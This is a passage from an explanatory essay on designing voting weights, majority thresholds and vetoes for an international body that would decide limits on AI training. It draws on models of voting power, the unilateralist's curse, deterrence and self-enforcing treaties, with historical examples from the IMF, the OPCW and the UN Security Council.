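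Critics of Penrose's rule object that it assumes people vote independently of one another. People in the same country read the same news, work in the same economy and live under the same government, so they tend to have similar opinions. Barberà and Jackson model this by dividing each country into groups, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree. If every group contains a million people, Germany has 83 groups and Italy 58, and their weights are 7.3 and 6.1, roughly proportional to the square roots of their populations. If every country instead has the same number of groups, so that larger countries have larger groups, weights should be proportional to population.

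Kurz and colleagues use a model to explain why shared national opinion moves weights towards population so quickly. In the model, countries choose a point on a policy scale, and each delegate takes the position of the middle voter at home. If voters' opinions are independent, the middle voter of a very large country is almost always close to the centre of opinion across all countries, where the group's decision also tends to fall. The large country is therefore decisive more often than its votes would suggest, and square-root weights correct for this.

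Suppose that events also shift opinion across a whole country, typically by one-hundredth of the spread of opinion among individuals. If opinions are normally distributed, the model implies that a country of 100 million should have about 99 times as many votes as a country of one million, instead of 10 times. If opinion on AI limits does divide along national lines and people's stakes are similar, weights close to population seem better for achieving equal influence or the greatest total benefit.

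The best weights can also depend on whether the goal is to maximise people's total expected benefit or to spread expected benefits as equally as possible. Beisbart and Bovens (2007) compared these goals in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules for boards of representatives*. If interests within a country are unrelated, square-root weights are best for both. If everyone in a country has the same interests, maximising the total requires population weights, but equalising benefits requires one vote per country. In that case, each person gets their way exactly when their country does, so people have equal chances only if countries do. This is an argument for one state, one vote that does not depend on sovereignty, but the rule would let a majority of small countries impose a loss on a far larger number of people.

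### Why countries vote as blocs

A country with 10 votes could split them, casting 6 for a proposal and 4 against if 60% of its residents favoured it. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022), in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma*, found that groups deciding whether to split their votes face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each group serves its own members best by casting all its votes for the side that most of them prefer. But if no group has half of the total weight, some other arrangement would always make every group better off than if they all voted as blocs.

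Splitting each group's votes in proportion to its members' opinions is one such arrangement when there are many groups whose preferences are independent and lean towards neither side. Using a model of US presidential elections, Kikuchi and Koriyama calculated that it would benefit all fifty states and the District of Columbia. An international body would struggle to adopt it because each government would have to report how much opposition it faces at home and could gain by understating it.

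Countries can also form blocs. Suppose the five states have one vote each, and C, D and E agree to all vote for whatever a majority of the three prefers. They have three of the five votes, so they always win. Their combined benefit rises from 3 to 4 per vote, but A and B now have no influence, and their combined benefit falls from 4.125 to zero. The total drops from 7.125 to 4. A rule that is only slightly inefficient when states vote independently can therefore become very inefficient once they coordinate.

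### Rules for unpredictable preferences

The founders of a body are unlikely to know which alliances will form or how often members will agree. Nakada and colleagues propose a minimum test for a voting rule under this uncertainty. At least one member must get the result it wants more than half of the time, whatever the pattern of preferences turns out to be. If a rule fails this test, then under some pattern of preferences every member would do at least as well if the body always did the opposite of what the rule prescribes.

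Unanimity is a poor rule because it can leave every state getting its way less often. Suppose four of the five states favour each proposal and one opposes it, with each state equally often the opponent. Under unanimity nothing passes, so each state gets its way only a fifth of the time. If every proposal passed, each would get its way four-fifths of the time.

Nakada and colleagues prove that the only rules that always pass the test are weighted majorities in which ties are impossible. Requiring 10 votes out of 19 qualifies, as does a simple majority of five equal votes. If a sixth state joined with one vote, the simple majority would need a tie-breaker, such as a casting vote for the chair. A two-thirds majority with equal votes fails. But the test assumes that wrongly passing a proposal is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, so it cannot rule out supermajorities for decisions where one of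 these mistakes is much worse.

The test also doesn't help choose the weights, since even a rule that lets A decide everything passes it. And a rule can be efficient but still shut some members out. If A and B always vote together, their 11 votes defeat the other 8 every time. This maximises the total benefit, because A and B have more at stake, but C, D and E never affect a decision, so they would need some other reason to remain members.

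### Weights and power at the IMF

Each of the IMF's 191 members has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its quota. The quota is mainly the member's financial contribution, but it also affects how much the member can borrow. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) reports that the United States has 16.49% of the votes on the Board of Governors, the IMF's highest decision-making body. Japan has 6.14% and China 6.08%. Most decisions there need half the votes, and some important ones need 85%.

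At the 50% threshold, the United States has 23.26% of the Banzhaf power, far more than its share of the votes, while Japan has 5.54% and China 5.49%. At the 85% threshold, power looks surprisingly equal, with the United States, Japan, China and Germany each holding 2.90%. Luxembourg's share rises from 0.27% at the 50% threshold to 0.48% at the 85% threshold.

The United States is still powerful when the threshold is 85%, since it holds the only veto. But if all 191 members vote at random, the few combinations that reach 85% nearly always need Japan, China and Germany as well, so these countries are decisive almost as often as the United States. The same thing happens in the five-state body if a proposal needs 17 of the 19 votes. A, B and D then have equal power, and only 3 of the 32 possible combinations of votes pass a proposal, compared with 16 when 10 votes are enough.

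The Banzhaf measure assumes that members vote at random, so it understates the American advantage in the situations where a veto is most useful. If nearly every member supports a proposal, the United States can still block it alone, whereas Japan needs allies with almost 9% of the votes.

Petróczy calculated every member's power at each threshold from 50% to 87%. Power was closest to voting weight at 58% or 59%, depending on how she measured the difference. At 58%, the United States would have 16.93% of the power, and no member's power would differ from its weight by more than about 3%. But only 26% of possible vote combinations would pass a proposal, compared with about half under a bare majority.

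Whether this would be an improvement depends on the goal, because bringing power into line with voting weights can reduce the total benefit. If the five states raised their threshold from 10 votes to 11, A's share of power would fall from 38% to 31%, very close to its 32% of the votes, but the total benefit would fall from 7.625 to 7.5. The IMF's weights also do not directly measure stakes. The formula that guides quotas uses national output, openness to the world economy, economic variability and reserves, and actual voting shares still differ substantially from the formula's results. A country negotiating a rescue loan may have far more at stake in a decision than its share of world output suggests.

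A country can also gain voting power while losing voting weight. Petróczy cites a study of an earlier IMF reform in which this was due to happen to 38 countries. Governments that negotiate only over their share of the votes may therefore misjudge how much power they are gaining or losing.

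## How large a majority should a decision about catastrophe need?

Efficient weights determine how many votes each state gets, but not how many votes a proposal needs to pass. A bare majority is the best threshold if wrongly passing a proposal does as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. In decisions about catastrophe, these harms are often unequal. Wrongly permitting a dangerous experiment may kill millions of people, while wrongly forbidding a safe one may only delay its benefits.

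### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose every state loses k times as much when a proposal it opposes passes as it gains when a proposal it favours passes. If the states in favour have Y of the T votes, and votes match stakes, then passing the proposal gives its supporters Y and costs its opponents k(T − Y). It does more good than harm when

Y > k(T − Y), or equivalently Y > T × k/(k + 1).

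The efficient threshold is therefore k/(k + 1) of the votes, as Barberà and Jackson proved, while the weights stay the same.

If k is 4, a proposal in the five-state body needs more than four-fifths of the 19 votes, which means at least 16. A, B and D each gain a veto, because the other states have at most 15 votes without them. C and E can block a proposal together but not alone. Letting them block it is efficient even though they are small, because if they are the only opponents, the other three gain 15 and they lose 4 × 4 = 16.

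If each state is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, raising the threshold from 10 votes to 16 turns an average loss of 4.7 per proposal into an average benefit of 1.2, compared with rejecting everything. With a threshold of 10, the states would be better off without the body.

The formula also gives the k that would justify an existing threshold. A two-thirds majority is efficient if k is 2, and the IMF's 85% is efficient if k is 5.7. Barberà and Jackson calculated that the 73.9% threshold in the European Union's Nice Treaty would be efficient if k were about 3, and the 65% in its proposed constitution if k were about 1.9. Among 193 states with equal votes and stakes, unanimity would be efficient only if k were above 192.

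If k differs between states, a single threshold may not be enough. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three countries have equal stakes, except that the third would lose more than twice as much from an unwanted change as either of the others could gain from a wanted one. The best rule is a simple majority plus a veto for the third country, which Barberà and Jackson compare to the Security Council. But this argument supports a veto for the country with the most to lose, which may not be the most powerful. Giving powerful countries vetoes to keep them from leaving needs a different justification.

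### A high threshold protects the default

A high threshold makes the default hard to change, so it helps to prevent a catastrophe only if the default is safe. Suppose that A wants to start a large training run, and that wrongly allowing such runs does four times as much harm as wrongly forbidding them. If training is illegal without the body's permission, permission should need 16 votes. If training is legal until the body forbids it, the body votes on a ban instead, and wrongly passing the ban does a quarter as much harm as wrongly rejecting it. So k is 1/4, and a ban should need only a fifth of the votes, which rounds up to 4, few enough for D to impose it alone.

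These two rules have the same effect, since both let any states with 4 votes between them stop the training. The danger is that a body will adopt a 16-vote threshold because the subject is serious, but apply it to bans.

| Default | Votes needed to change it | Average benefit compared with a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Training is illegal | 16 to permit it | 1.2 |
| Training is legal | 4 to forbid it | 1.2 |
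| Either | 10 | −4.7 |
| Training is legal | 16 to forbid it | −22 |

International law usually allows an activity unless states have agreed to ban it. The founders of a body could reverse this by agreeing that certain kinds of training need permission, but A and B would have to consent to that first. The founders would also need to watch for expiry dates, because if a ban lapses after two years, training becomes legal again and a 16-vote threshold makes the ban hard to renew.

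Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a challenge inspection of another member it suspects of cheating, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. According to the *Executive Council* page of the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, the council generally needs a two-thirds majority for decisions of substance but a three-quarters majority to stop a challenge inspection. The suspect's allies therefore need far more votes to prevent an inspection than they would if the council had to approve it.

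Such a default has no effect unless a state makes a request. In April 2018, the United States led a missile strike on Syrian chemical weapons facilities. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) quotes an arms control expert who asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection instead, if it had enough intelligence to choose the targets.

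A ban isn't always the safe default. If the proposal is to release a vaccine during a pandemic, delay may be the worse mistake, and a high threshold for approval would be harmful. A body that handles several kinds of danger will probably need more than one threshold.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

The formula for k leaves out the effort of reaching a decision. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock include it in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, which imagines a person choosing a voting rule before knowing whether they will be on the winning side of each vote.

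This person faces two costs. The external cost is the harm they expect from other people's actions, including decisions that go against them. It falls as the threshold rises, and reaches zero at unanimity because this person can then block anything harmful. The decision cost is the time and effort spent on reaching agreement. It rises with the threshold, and steeply near unanimity, when no member can be replaced and each can hold out for most of the gains. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two costs. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another of their chapters, points out that counting decision costs alone would favour dictatorship.

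Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a group should use different thresholds for different kinds of decision. When a decision could severely harm a member, for example by taking away its property, something close to unanimity may be worth the delay. They see nothing special about a bare majority, and think 51% is hardly better than 49%.

Decisions about catastrophe should need near-unanimity only when the group's own decision could cause the severe harm. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock accept that failing to act together also has a cost. They find unanimity best only if reaching agreement costs nothing, and they count deals that never happen as part of that cost. If the body is voting on whether to restrict dangerous training, a threshold near unanimity could be extremely harmful, because a failed deal could mean a fatal accident. If it is voting on whether to permit the training,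 a failed deal mainly means lost profits.

In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), the political scientist Douglas Rae criticised the ideal of deciding by consensus, including Buchanan and Tullock's version of it. He argued that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to others' authority, and that a universal right of consent is impossible. In the five-state body, a unanimity rule would protect A from limits it opposes, but D would then have to live with whatever A chose to train.

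Countries also know more about their future positions than Buchanan and Tullock assume. The two writers concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one side already has a clear advantage. A and B can foresee that limits on training will mostly apply to them. This is a reason to agree on thresholds for a new technology before it is obvious which countries will lead.

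### The unilateralist's curse

A free driver goes ahead because it wants more of some activity than others do. A state that wants what is best for everyone may also go ahead by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such mistakes become more likely as more actors can go ahead alone.

In their model, a project has a true value V that nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

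1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the probability that an error is below x.

Suppose the action's true value, V, is −1 and the actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. It rises because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

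The table shows what happens if the five states vote instead. The harmful project is worth −1 and the beneficial one +1, so each state judges either project correctly 84% of the time.

| States that must agree before the project goes ahead | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial project does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 18% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 3% |
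| 4 | 3 in 1,000 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

Letting any state proceed alone is the worst rule for harmful projects, and requiring unanimity is the worst for beneficial ones. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a veto has the same flaw as letting any state proceed, except that the most pessimistic member decides instead of the most optimistic. They favour a majority vote in many cases because it follows the middle estimate, so one badly mistaken state can't determine the result.

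States could also avoid the curse without voting, by becoming more cautious. In a version of the model where projects' values average zero and vary as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to the claim that the curse afflicts every actor. But this solution works only if every state knows how many others could act and trusts them to be equally cautious. In a race to develop AI, a state may doubt that its rivals will hold back.

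If states do vote, they must decide who takes part. Including only states able to carry out the project is simple, but it can bias the vote toward going ahead, because states that judged the technology too dangerous and stopped developing it would have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also question whether a state that intends to proceed whatever the result should get a vote, since it is not making the same sacrifice as the others.

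One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret US documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit that conformity might not have improved the historical record, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. But they also suggest that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to the worst risks, because an experiment that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it.

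### When states disagree about facts

In the unilateralist's curse, states share a goal but disagree about whether a project will achieve it. They need a different voting threshold from states whose interests conflict. Suppose five states have equal stakes and equal votes, and k is the size of a loss relative to a gain. If their interests conflict, unanimity is the best rule whenever k is above 4, because one opponent would lose more than four supporters would gain. If they share a goal and each is right 84% of the time, three votes are enough until k reaches 5.3, and unanimity is best only when k is above 149. These last two figures assume that harmful and beneficial projects are equally common.

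If five states share a goal and four vote yes, their votes are strong evidence that the fifth is mistaken in voting no. But when the states' interests conflict, the other votes do nothing to reduce the fifth state's loss.

If the aim is to find the right answer, better-informed voters should also have more votes. Nitzan and Paroush studied groups whose members have identical objectives but differ in their ability to identify the right choice, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If a voter is right with probability p, and voters' errors are independent, the best weight is the log-odds of being right:

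log(p/(1 − p)).

A voter who is right half of the time gets no weight, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41 (using natural logarithms), and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. The 90% voter should therefore prevail even if four 60% voters all vote the other way. Letting the 90% voter decide alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, whereas a simple majority of the five is right only 79% of the time. Nitzan and Paroush's *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, a single expert or something in between.

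How bad each of the two mistakes is again affects only the threshold. In *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, Dietrich derives a rule that amounts to approving a proposal when the probability that it is right, given everyone's votes, is above k/(k + 1). This is the same fraction as before, now applied to a probability instead of a share of the votes. If wrongly approving a proposal is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it (k = 4), the probability must be above 80%. When each state is right 84% of the time, three yes votes against two no votes give a probability of 84%, which is enough for approval.

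States could report probabilities instead of voting yes or no. Suppose two states put the chance that a project is safe at 90% and 80%, and the other three put it at 40%. In a yes-or-no vote, the majority would reject the project. But Dietrich's formula gives a 91% chance that it is safe, if the reports are honest, accurate on average and based on independent evidence, and the project was equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand. Governments would have an incentive to exaggerate, and Dietrich calls the independence assumption quite radical. If all five states relied on the same laboratory's safety tests, their reports would contain much less information than they appeared to.

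The best-informed states may also have the strongest interest in the result. A's government probably knows more than D's about A's AI systems, but it stands to profit from them. Dietrich's formula can account for this by giving a state's yes and no votes different weights, whereas extra votes for expertise would count both equally. If A approves 95% of safe projects but also 60% of dangerous ones, its yes vote should have a weight of log(0.95/0.6) = 0.46, and its no vote log(0.4/0.05) = 2.08. A's assurance that its own system is safe is weak evidence, and a warning from A should count over four times as much.

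### False alarms and missed attacks

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies this approach to a single catastrophic decision. It presents a mathematical model of a hypothetical alliance that jointly owns its nuclear weapons and votes on whether to retaliate against a suspected attack. NATO members share some of the benefits of nuclear deterrence, but each country with nuclear weapons controls its own.

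In the model, each member votes to retaliate with probability p if the attack is real and q if it is a false alarm. The alliance retaliates if the votes in favour reach a threshold. A lower threshold makes retaliation against a real attack more likely, which strengthens deterrence, but also increases the risk of retaliating by mistake. If an attacker would gain B from an unanswered attack and lose C if the alliance retaliated, it attacks when the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C).

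For four members with equal votes, p = 0.85 and q = 0.05, Aambø's formulas give these error rates:

| Votes needed to retaliate | Chance of not answering a real attack | Chance of retaliating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.05% |
| 4 | 48% | Less than 1 in 100,000 |

Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes across 14 sets of probabilities. He scored each by the chance that a real attack would draw more weighted votes for retaliation than a false alarm would. Equal votes did best, averaging 0.93, closely followed by a scheme that gave slightly more votes to members with better technology. Giving one country all the votes scored 0.72. Unequal weights did better than equal ones when they matched members' actual accuracy, but worse when they didn't, so an alliance that is unsure which members judge best has a reason to choose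 equal votes.

The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls majority rule although it is only half. The alliance answered 92% of real attacks and retaliated after 12% of false alarms, excluding one set in which members were little better than guessing. An attack would then be worthwhile only if the attacker stood to gain about 11.5 times as much from an unanswered attack as it would lose from retaliation.

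A 12% chance of nuclear retaliation after a false alarm is worryingly high. Aambø chose the best threshold by subtracting the rate of mistaken retaliation from the rate of correct retaliation, which treats a mistaken retaliation and a missed attack as equally bad and ignores how often false alarms occur. With the probabilities in the table, if real attacks are as common as false alarms, requiring three votes becomes better than requiring two once a mistaken retaliation is 7.2 times as bad as a missed attack. If false alarms are ten times as common as attacks, requiring three votes is better even when the two errors are equally bad.

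The low error rates also depend on members judging independently, which Aambø considers highly unlikely because allies share intelligence. With a threshold of two, four independent members would retaliate after 1.4% of false alarms. If all four relied on one warning system and always voted the same way, they would retaliate after 5%, whatever the threshold.

The method applies to any decision with these two kinds of error, such as whether to close borders when a new virus appears or to shut down an AI system that behaves suspiciously. Aambø chose the probabilities for illustration, so the error rates do not carry over to those decisions. The deterrence part applies only when someone is choosing whether to cause the harm, so it is irrelevant to a virus but could apply to a developer tempted to break a limit on training. If the developer would gain three times as much from breaking the limit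 as it would lose from sanctions, sanctions must be at least 75% likely to deter it. With the table's probabilities, requiring three votes out of four gives an 89% chance of sanctions, but requiring unanimity gives only 52%.

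## When does a country need a veto to join and comply?

Even the best voting weights and thresholds fail if countries stay out of the body or ignore its decisions. Macé and Treibich studied how a voting rule should change when countries are free to do either in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* (2021). They found that the countries with the least incentive to cooperate should get more votes than their stakes alone would justify. If nobody can enforce decisions, some countries may also need a veto.

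### What it costs to get a country to join

*On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* (Macé and Treibich, 2018) adds one step before the vote and one after it to Barberà and Jackson's model. First, countries decide whether to form a body with a given voting rule, before they know what it will vote on. Each country then learns how much a proposal would help or hurt it, and they vote. Finally, each decides whether to carry out the result. If any country refuses to join, the body never forms and every country gets only what it could get alone.

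A country therefore joins only if

average benefit under the voting rule ≥ outside option.

A country will join only if it gains enough from doing so, which is called its participation constraint. The best voting rule produces the highest total benefit while meeting this constraint for every country. If a country gains more than enough to join, its voting weight equals its stake. If it gains only just enough, its weight may have to be larger than its stake, as though each unit of its benefit counted for more than one.

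In the five-state body, A expects an average of 3.75 per vote when votes match stakes. If A can get 5 alone, it stays out. Giving A three votes and the others one each raises A's average to 5.25, above what it gets alone, because A then loses only when all four others oppose it. The total benefit falls from 7.625 to 6.875. Only B and D lose from the change, with B's average dropping from 1.875 to 0.625 and D's from 1.5 to 0.5.

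A slightly better rule would give A 9 votes and leave the others with 5, 2, 4 and 2. Some votes would then tie 11 to 11. If a lottery gave A a five-sixths chance of winning each tie, A would average exactly 5 and the total would be 7. Governments are unlikely to settle limits on AI by lottery, though, so they would probably have to accept the cruder rule.

Extra votes can't always keep everyone in. To average 5, A has to get its way in 11 votes out of 12. B agrees with A only half the time, so B can then get its way in at most 7 votes out of 12, for an average of 0.83. If B can average more than that on its own, no voting rule will persuade both developers to join.

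The country with the least incentive to cooperate may also be a weak one that gains little because it often disagrees with the majority or has too few votes to affect the outcome. Macé and Treibich show that when countries differ only in population and someone can enforce decisions, weights should be proportional to population, except that the smallest countries should all get the same minimum weight. In the five-state body, C averages 0.25 under stake weights. If C could get 0.5 alone by selling chips to whomever it liked, it would stay out too. It would still join a body with equal votes, which is worth 0.75 to it.

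### Why an outvoted member may defy the result

A country that was willing to join may still refuse to carry out a particular decision. Macé and Treibich illustrate this with five countries that vote repeatedly on embargoes against tax havens. An embargo works only if all five take part. It gives Country 1 a gain of 1 a third of the time and a loss of 2 otherwise. It gives each of the other countries a gain of 2 two-thirds of the time and a loss of 1 otherwise. The table converts Macé and Treibich's results into averages per proposal.

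| Rule | Country 1 | Each other country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body, so an embargo happens only if all five want it | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each, simple majority | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for country 1, simple majority | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes for country 1, five of seven votes needed | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

With equal votes, country 1 would rather have no body. Three votes are just enough to make it join. But it would then lose nothing if the body collapsed, so it has no reason to obey when the other four outvote it.

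Let δ be how much a country values a benefit at the next vote relative to the same benefit now. If defiance ends cooperation for good, an outvoted member complies only if

cost of complying now ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (average benefit of membership − outside option).

Macé and Treibich set δ at 5/6, which makes a permanent gain of 1 per vote worth 5 today. The last rule in the table gives country 1 a veto. Country 1 gets 0.23 more per vote from membership than from its outside option, a gain worth about 1.15 today. That isn't enough for it to accept an embargo that leaves it 2 worse off, but it can veto any such embargo. The other countries never lose more than 1 from an embargo, and their future gains are worth about 1.07, so they comply without vetoes.

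State A faces the same temptation. Suppose A has three votes and the other four impose a limit on its training. If A obeys, it loses 6, and if it trains anyway, it gains 6. Defying the limit is therefore worth 12 more than obeying it, while membership is worth only 0.25 more than going alone each time the members vote. Even if A cared about the future as much as the present, it would need to expect 48 more rounds of voting to make obedience worthwhile, which would take almost ten years at five rounds a year.

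If A gets a veto as well as its three votes, a proposal passes when A and at least one other state support it. The other states then can't impose a limit on A against its will, so A never has to choose whether to obey one. A can still lose when it wants a limit and the others refuse, but then there is no decision for it to defy. A's average rises to 5.625, while the total falls to 6.44.

A's veto gives B less reason to comply, because B's average gain falls to 0.31 per vote. If A and one other state impose a limit on B, B gains 10 by ignoring it, as much as it would gain from staying a member for 32 votes. Giving B a veto too would solve this, but B would then block half of the proposals A wanted. A would average at most 3 per vote and would leave. A country's veto can therefore lose its value to that country when another country gets one.

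Macé and Treibich find that when countries differ only in population and nobody enforces decisions, the best workable rule gives a veto either to every country or to none. A veto for only some countries needs another justification, such as their having a better outside option or more to lose.

### When unanimity beats majority rule

Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* studies when every member should have a veto. In its model, members are identical when they choose the voting rule, and none of them knows which side of future votes it will be on. As in the embargo example, an action works only if every member takes part.

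Suppose five such members each gain 1 from half of all proposals and lose 1 from the other half, independently of one another. Their formula gives these results:

| Votes needed | Average benefit per member | Lowest δ at which outvoted members comply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.03 | Any |

Requiring four votes instead of three makes compliance harder. An outvoted member still loses 1 by complying, but membership is worth less, so it has less to lose by defying the others. Unanimity works however little members care about the future, because no member has to act against its own wishes. Maggi and Morelli therefore find that the best self-enforcing rule is either unanimity or the rule that would be best if someone could enforce it, never a threshold in between.

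Unanimity is better when governments are unstable or the body votes rarely, because future cooperation then counts for less. Majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to agree. If all five members in the example wanted the same thing half of the time and formed independent views otherwise, a δ of 0.74 would be enough to sustain majority rule. Agreement also makes unanimity work better, but compliance depends on how much an outvoted member would lose if cooperation ended.

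For some values of δ, members would obey a majority vote on minor issues but not on major ones. The best system then uses majority rule for minor issues and unanimity for major ones. Maggi and Morelli compare this to the European Union, which decides most issues by majority but requires unanimity for sensitive ones such as foreign policy and the admission of new members.

Maggi and Morelli suggested, but did not work out, that powerful members might need vetoes when other members did not. Macé and Treibich developed the theory for unequal members. Both models apply best to a limit on AI training when a single defector can ruin it. Country A could probably do so, but Country E, which has no frontier developers, could not. Maggi and Morelli find that when an action can succeed without everyone, the willing members can sometimes go ahead alone, so a state whose absence hardly matters has little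 claim to a veto.

### The bargain of 1945

The victors of the Second World War insisted on vetoes in the UN Security Council as a condition of joining. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) describes how the American senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates. He told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the charter. The committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions.

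James finds that the leaders of all four sponsoring powers, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China, wanted a veto in the UN Security Council, although it is often claimed that Stalin forced it on the United States. They disagreed about whether a country should be able to veto action in a dispute it was involved in. The Americans and British could accept a duty to abstain more easily because they expected to have many friends on the Council, while the Soviet Union expected none. This fits Macé and Treibich's theory, in which a country needs more protection if it expects to be outvoted often.

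The need for a veto explains less well why five countries got one. James concludes that only the American, British and Soviet vetoes were indispensable. Britain wanted France to have one as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in Europe and because France also had a colonial empire. The United States wanted China to have one as a counterweight in Asia. Before the conference, France had signalled that it would not take a permanent seat.

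Not every demand was a real condition of joining. Late in the conference, the Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, insisted that the veto should cover even the discussion of a dispute. When an American envoy raised this with Stalin in Moscow, Stalin called it an insignificant matter and gave way. The other governments would have conceded too much if they had taken Molotov at his word. They never tested the demand for a veto over the use of force in this way, so we can't know whether the great powers would have joined without that veto.

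Caro-Burnett (2020), in *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations*, modelled a self-enforcing body with unequal members and found that the best rule can resemble the Security Council, with voting power concentrated in a changing subset of countries. He got this result by counting only the founders' benefits when choosing the rule. His model may explain why the founders chose such a council, but it doesn't show that the council was best for everyone.

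The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, shows that a veto may not be enough to make a country join or stay. The League required all members present to agree to nearly every decision, partly to win over the US Senate. The Senate still rejected the treaty. Critics of the treaty objected to its commitment to defend other members' territory, and a veto over future votes offered no protection against that. Japan and Germany joined but left in the 1930s.

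### Vetoes over violations and over a treaty's start

In June 1946, the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and none could veto it. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted to ban atomic weapons first, and it refused to give up its veto.

The United States still wanted to keep the veto for other purposes. In a debate that December, a delegate from the world's youngest republic pointed out that Senator Connally had said the United States would not tolerate a veto over disarmament, yet it had voted against even a mild Cuban proposal for a committee to study the Charter and recommend amendments (United Nations, 1946).

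The participation constraint would predict the Soviet refusal. The Soviet Union would probably have been outvoted often, and it could build its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. The veto was one obstacle, and another was that Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its atomic weapons until the controls were working, while other countries submitted to inspection.

Baruch had a good reason to refuse a veto, because it would have let a country block its own punishment. The argument from self-enforcement doesn't support such a veto either, because a limit on training works only if the developer obeys it, while other states can impose sanctions without the developer's cooperation. A country might therefore need a veto over new obligations but not over the enforcement of those it has already accepted. It may still refuse to join without a veto over enforcement if it expects to break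 the rules or doubts that the other members will judge it fairly.

The rules for bringing a treaty into force can also create vetoes. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states, which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors, have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States, China and India.

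The UN Charter had a similar but much less demanding rule. According to the United Nations' *The San Francisco Conference*, the Charter needed ratification by the five permanent members and a majority of the other signatories, and it took effect within four months of signing. If each named state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, five states would all ratify 77% of the time, but 44 would all ratify only 10% of the time. Real ratifications are not independent, since governments often wait for their rivals, but a long list still gives many countries the power to block a treaty for everyone else.

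Such a list reassures each state that it won't be bound while a rival remains free. But the states on it can keep the treaty out of force without accepting any obligation. Naming a state makes sense only if the treaty would be nearly worthless without that state.

### Deadlock, bluffing and old powers

The obvious objection to vetoes is that they block action when it is most needed. James reports that vetoes, or the threat of them, have often stopped the UN from responding to mass atrocities. The Security Council was able to pass resolutions on the Korean War in June and July 1950 because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and so could not veto them. In the five-state body, A's veto defeats a limit that the other four states all want, even though they have 13 at stake and A has 6.

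The veto should be judged against what country A would do without it. If A would ignore the limit anyway, the veto does little harm on that vote and may preserve cooperation on others. If A would have obeyed, the veto has blocked a useful limit without any benefit.

Vetoes don't always produce deadlock, because members may choose not to use them. *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions* (Macé and Treibich, 2023) gives an example with three members and two kinds of proposals. The first kind is worth 5 to one member, 1 to another and −3 to the third. The second kind is worth 5 to one member and −1 to each of the other two. Each member is equally likely to be in any position, so all three do best on average if every proposal passes.

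In a single vote under unanimity, nothing passes. If the members vote repeatedly, they can agree to pass everything and to stop cooperating for good if anyone breaks the agreement. This works if δ is at least 0.75. Majority rule needs a higher δ, at least 0.83 if 80% of proposals are of the first kind. Those proposals would still pass by majority after cooperation ended, so members would lose less by breaking the agreement. The example assumes that each member knows how much the others have at stake. Members whose interests nearly always conflict would also lose little if cooperation ended.

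Countries can also bluff about their outside options. Suppose A could get only 3.5 alone. It would join under stake weights, which give it 3.75 on average. But if it claimed that it could get 5 alone, it might win three votes and raise its average to 5.25, and the other four would lose 2.25 between them. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiators who can declare in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. When an agreement needs unanimity, an inefficient outcome is always possible, and an efficient one is possible only if there are few enough negotiators and their declarations are likely enough to bind them.

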